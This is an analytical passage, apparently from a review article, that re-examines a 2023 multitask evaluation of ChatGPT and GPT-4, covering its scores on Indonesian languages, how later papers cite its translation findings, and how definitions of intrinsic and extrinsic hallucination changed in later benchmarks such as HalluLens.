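Bang and colleagues judged GPT-4 about equal to ChatGPT on most common language tasks. Kocoń and colleagues also found mixed results when they gave GPT-4 five of their tasks. It beat ChatGPT on three tests of meaning but did worse on two tests of emotion.

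GPT-4's results in Indonesian languages are harder to interpret. The team asked each model to name the language of a sentence and, separately, to say whether a sentence was positive, negative or neutral:

| Language | Sentiment, ChatGPT | Sentiment, GPT-4 | Naming the language, ChatGPT | Naming the language, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84% | 82% | 100% | 92% |
| Indonesian | 80% (elsewhere in the paper, 90%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
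| Javanese | 78% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| Buginese | 56% | 10% | 12% | 64% |

ChatGPT had judged the sentiment of Javanese sentences well but had never identified the language, whereas GPT-4 identified it nine times out of ten. For Buginese, GPT-4 was much better than ChatGPT at naming the language but scored far lower on sentiment, and the paper does not explain why.

Ignorance of Buginese alone does not explain GPT-4's 10% accuracy, since guessing among three answers would give about 33%. GPT-4 may have made the same mistake repeatedly, refused to answer, or replied in a form that the scoring did not accept. A misprint is unlikely, because macro F1, which averages a separate score for each of the three answers, is also very low at 12.37. For Indonesian, however, the paper reports a macro F1 of 89.56 for GPT-4 alongside an accuracy of 100%. Perfect accuracy on all three answers would make both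 figures 100, so something went wrong in at least part of this test.

### What other papers took from it

Later papers often cite the February evaluation for its broad conclusions, without the sample sizes. *All Languages Matter* (2023), a study of safety across languages, credits it with identifying weaknesses in low-resource languages, "particularly in language generation". The larger tests support the first part. The second part is doubtful, and the paper's own translation scores (ChrF++) show why:

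| Low-resource languages | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 27.75 | 39.03 | 54.9 |
| From English | 21.57 | 37.93 | 41.9 |

ChatGPT and the fine-tuned system both score lower when they have to write the low-resource language. ChatGPT reached about half of the fine-tuned system's score in both directions, so these averages don't show a special weakness in generation. The claim of such a weakness has to rest mainly on marks from one native speaker per language. GPT-4 reached 71% of the fine-tuned system's score when translating into English and 91% when translating from English, the opposite of the pattern the citation describes.

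López Espejel and colleagues repeat another conclusion, that ChatGPT was better at deduction than at induction. Their own GPT-3.5 scores fit it, with 25 on EntailmentBank (deduction) and 2 on CLUTRR (induction). But they took both tests from the original paper, and the tests differ in more than the type of reasoning they require. Using new questions from the same datasets does not remove those differences.

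### Hallucination under a new definition

Yejin Bang was later first author of *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark that keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefines "extrinsic". In 2023 the Hong Kong team judged a statement against the source or prompt. The new tests for extrinsic hallucination compare a model's output with its training data. The benchmark also separates hallucination from factuality, which is whether a statement is true in the world.

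The change would reclassify some of the 2023 examples. ChatGPT's correct list of the six countries in the Iran deal would no longer count as an extrinsic hallucination, assuming the list was in its training data. The train fares it made up would still count, unless its training data happened to support them.

Outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contains, so the benchmark described in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) takes questions from Wikipedia, on the stated assumption that models have trained on it. The benchmark also generates new questions for each test, so that a model cannot score well by memorising old ones.

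One of the three new tasks in HalluLens, NonExistentRefusal, rewards a model for declining to answer. The Hong Kong team had no fixed rule for scoring such replies in 2023.

Researchers still disagree about where to draw the line between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses *HalluLens* to test extrinsic hallucination and SQuAD's unanswerable questions to test intrinsic hallucination. On that approach, the 224 unanswerable questions that ChatGPT answered for Kocoń and colleagues would be evidence of frequent intrinsic hallucination, whereas Bang and colleagues reported hardly any. Under the definition Bang and colleagues used, such an answer is extrinsic unless it contradicts the passage.

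Researchers still distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination in 2026. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* tests intrinsic hallucination with RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents in which people have marked the unsupported words. It tests extrinsic hallucination with the three new *HalluLens* tasks. Scores from these tests cannot show whether models hallucinate less than ChatGPT did in December 2022, because the 2023 paper gives no overall rate and its examples follow the older definition.
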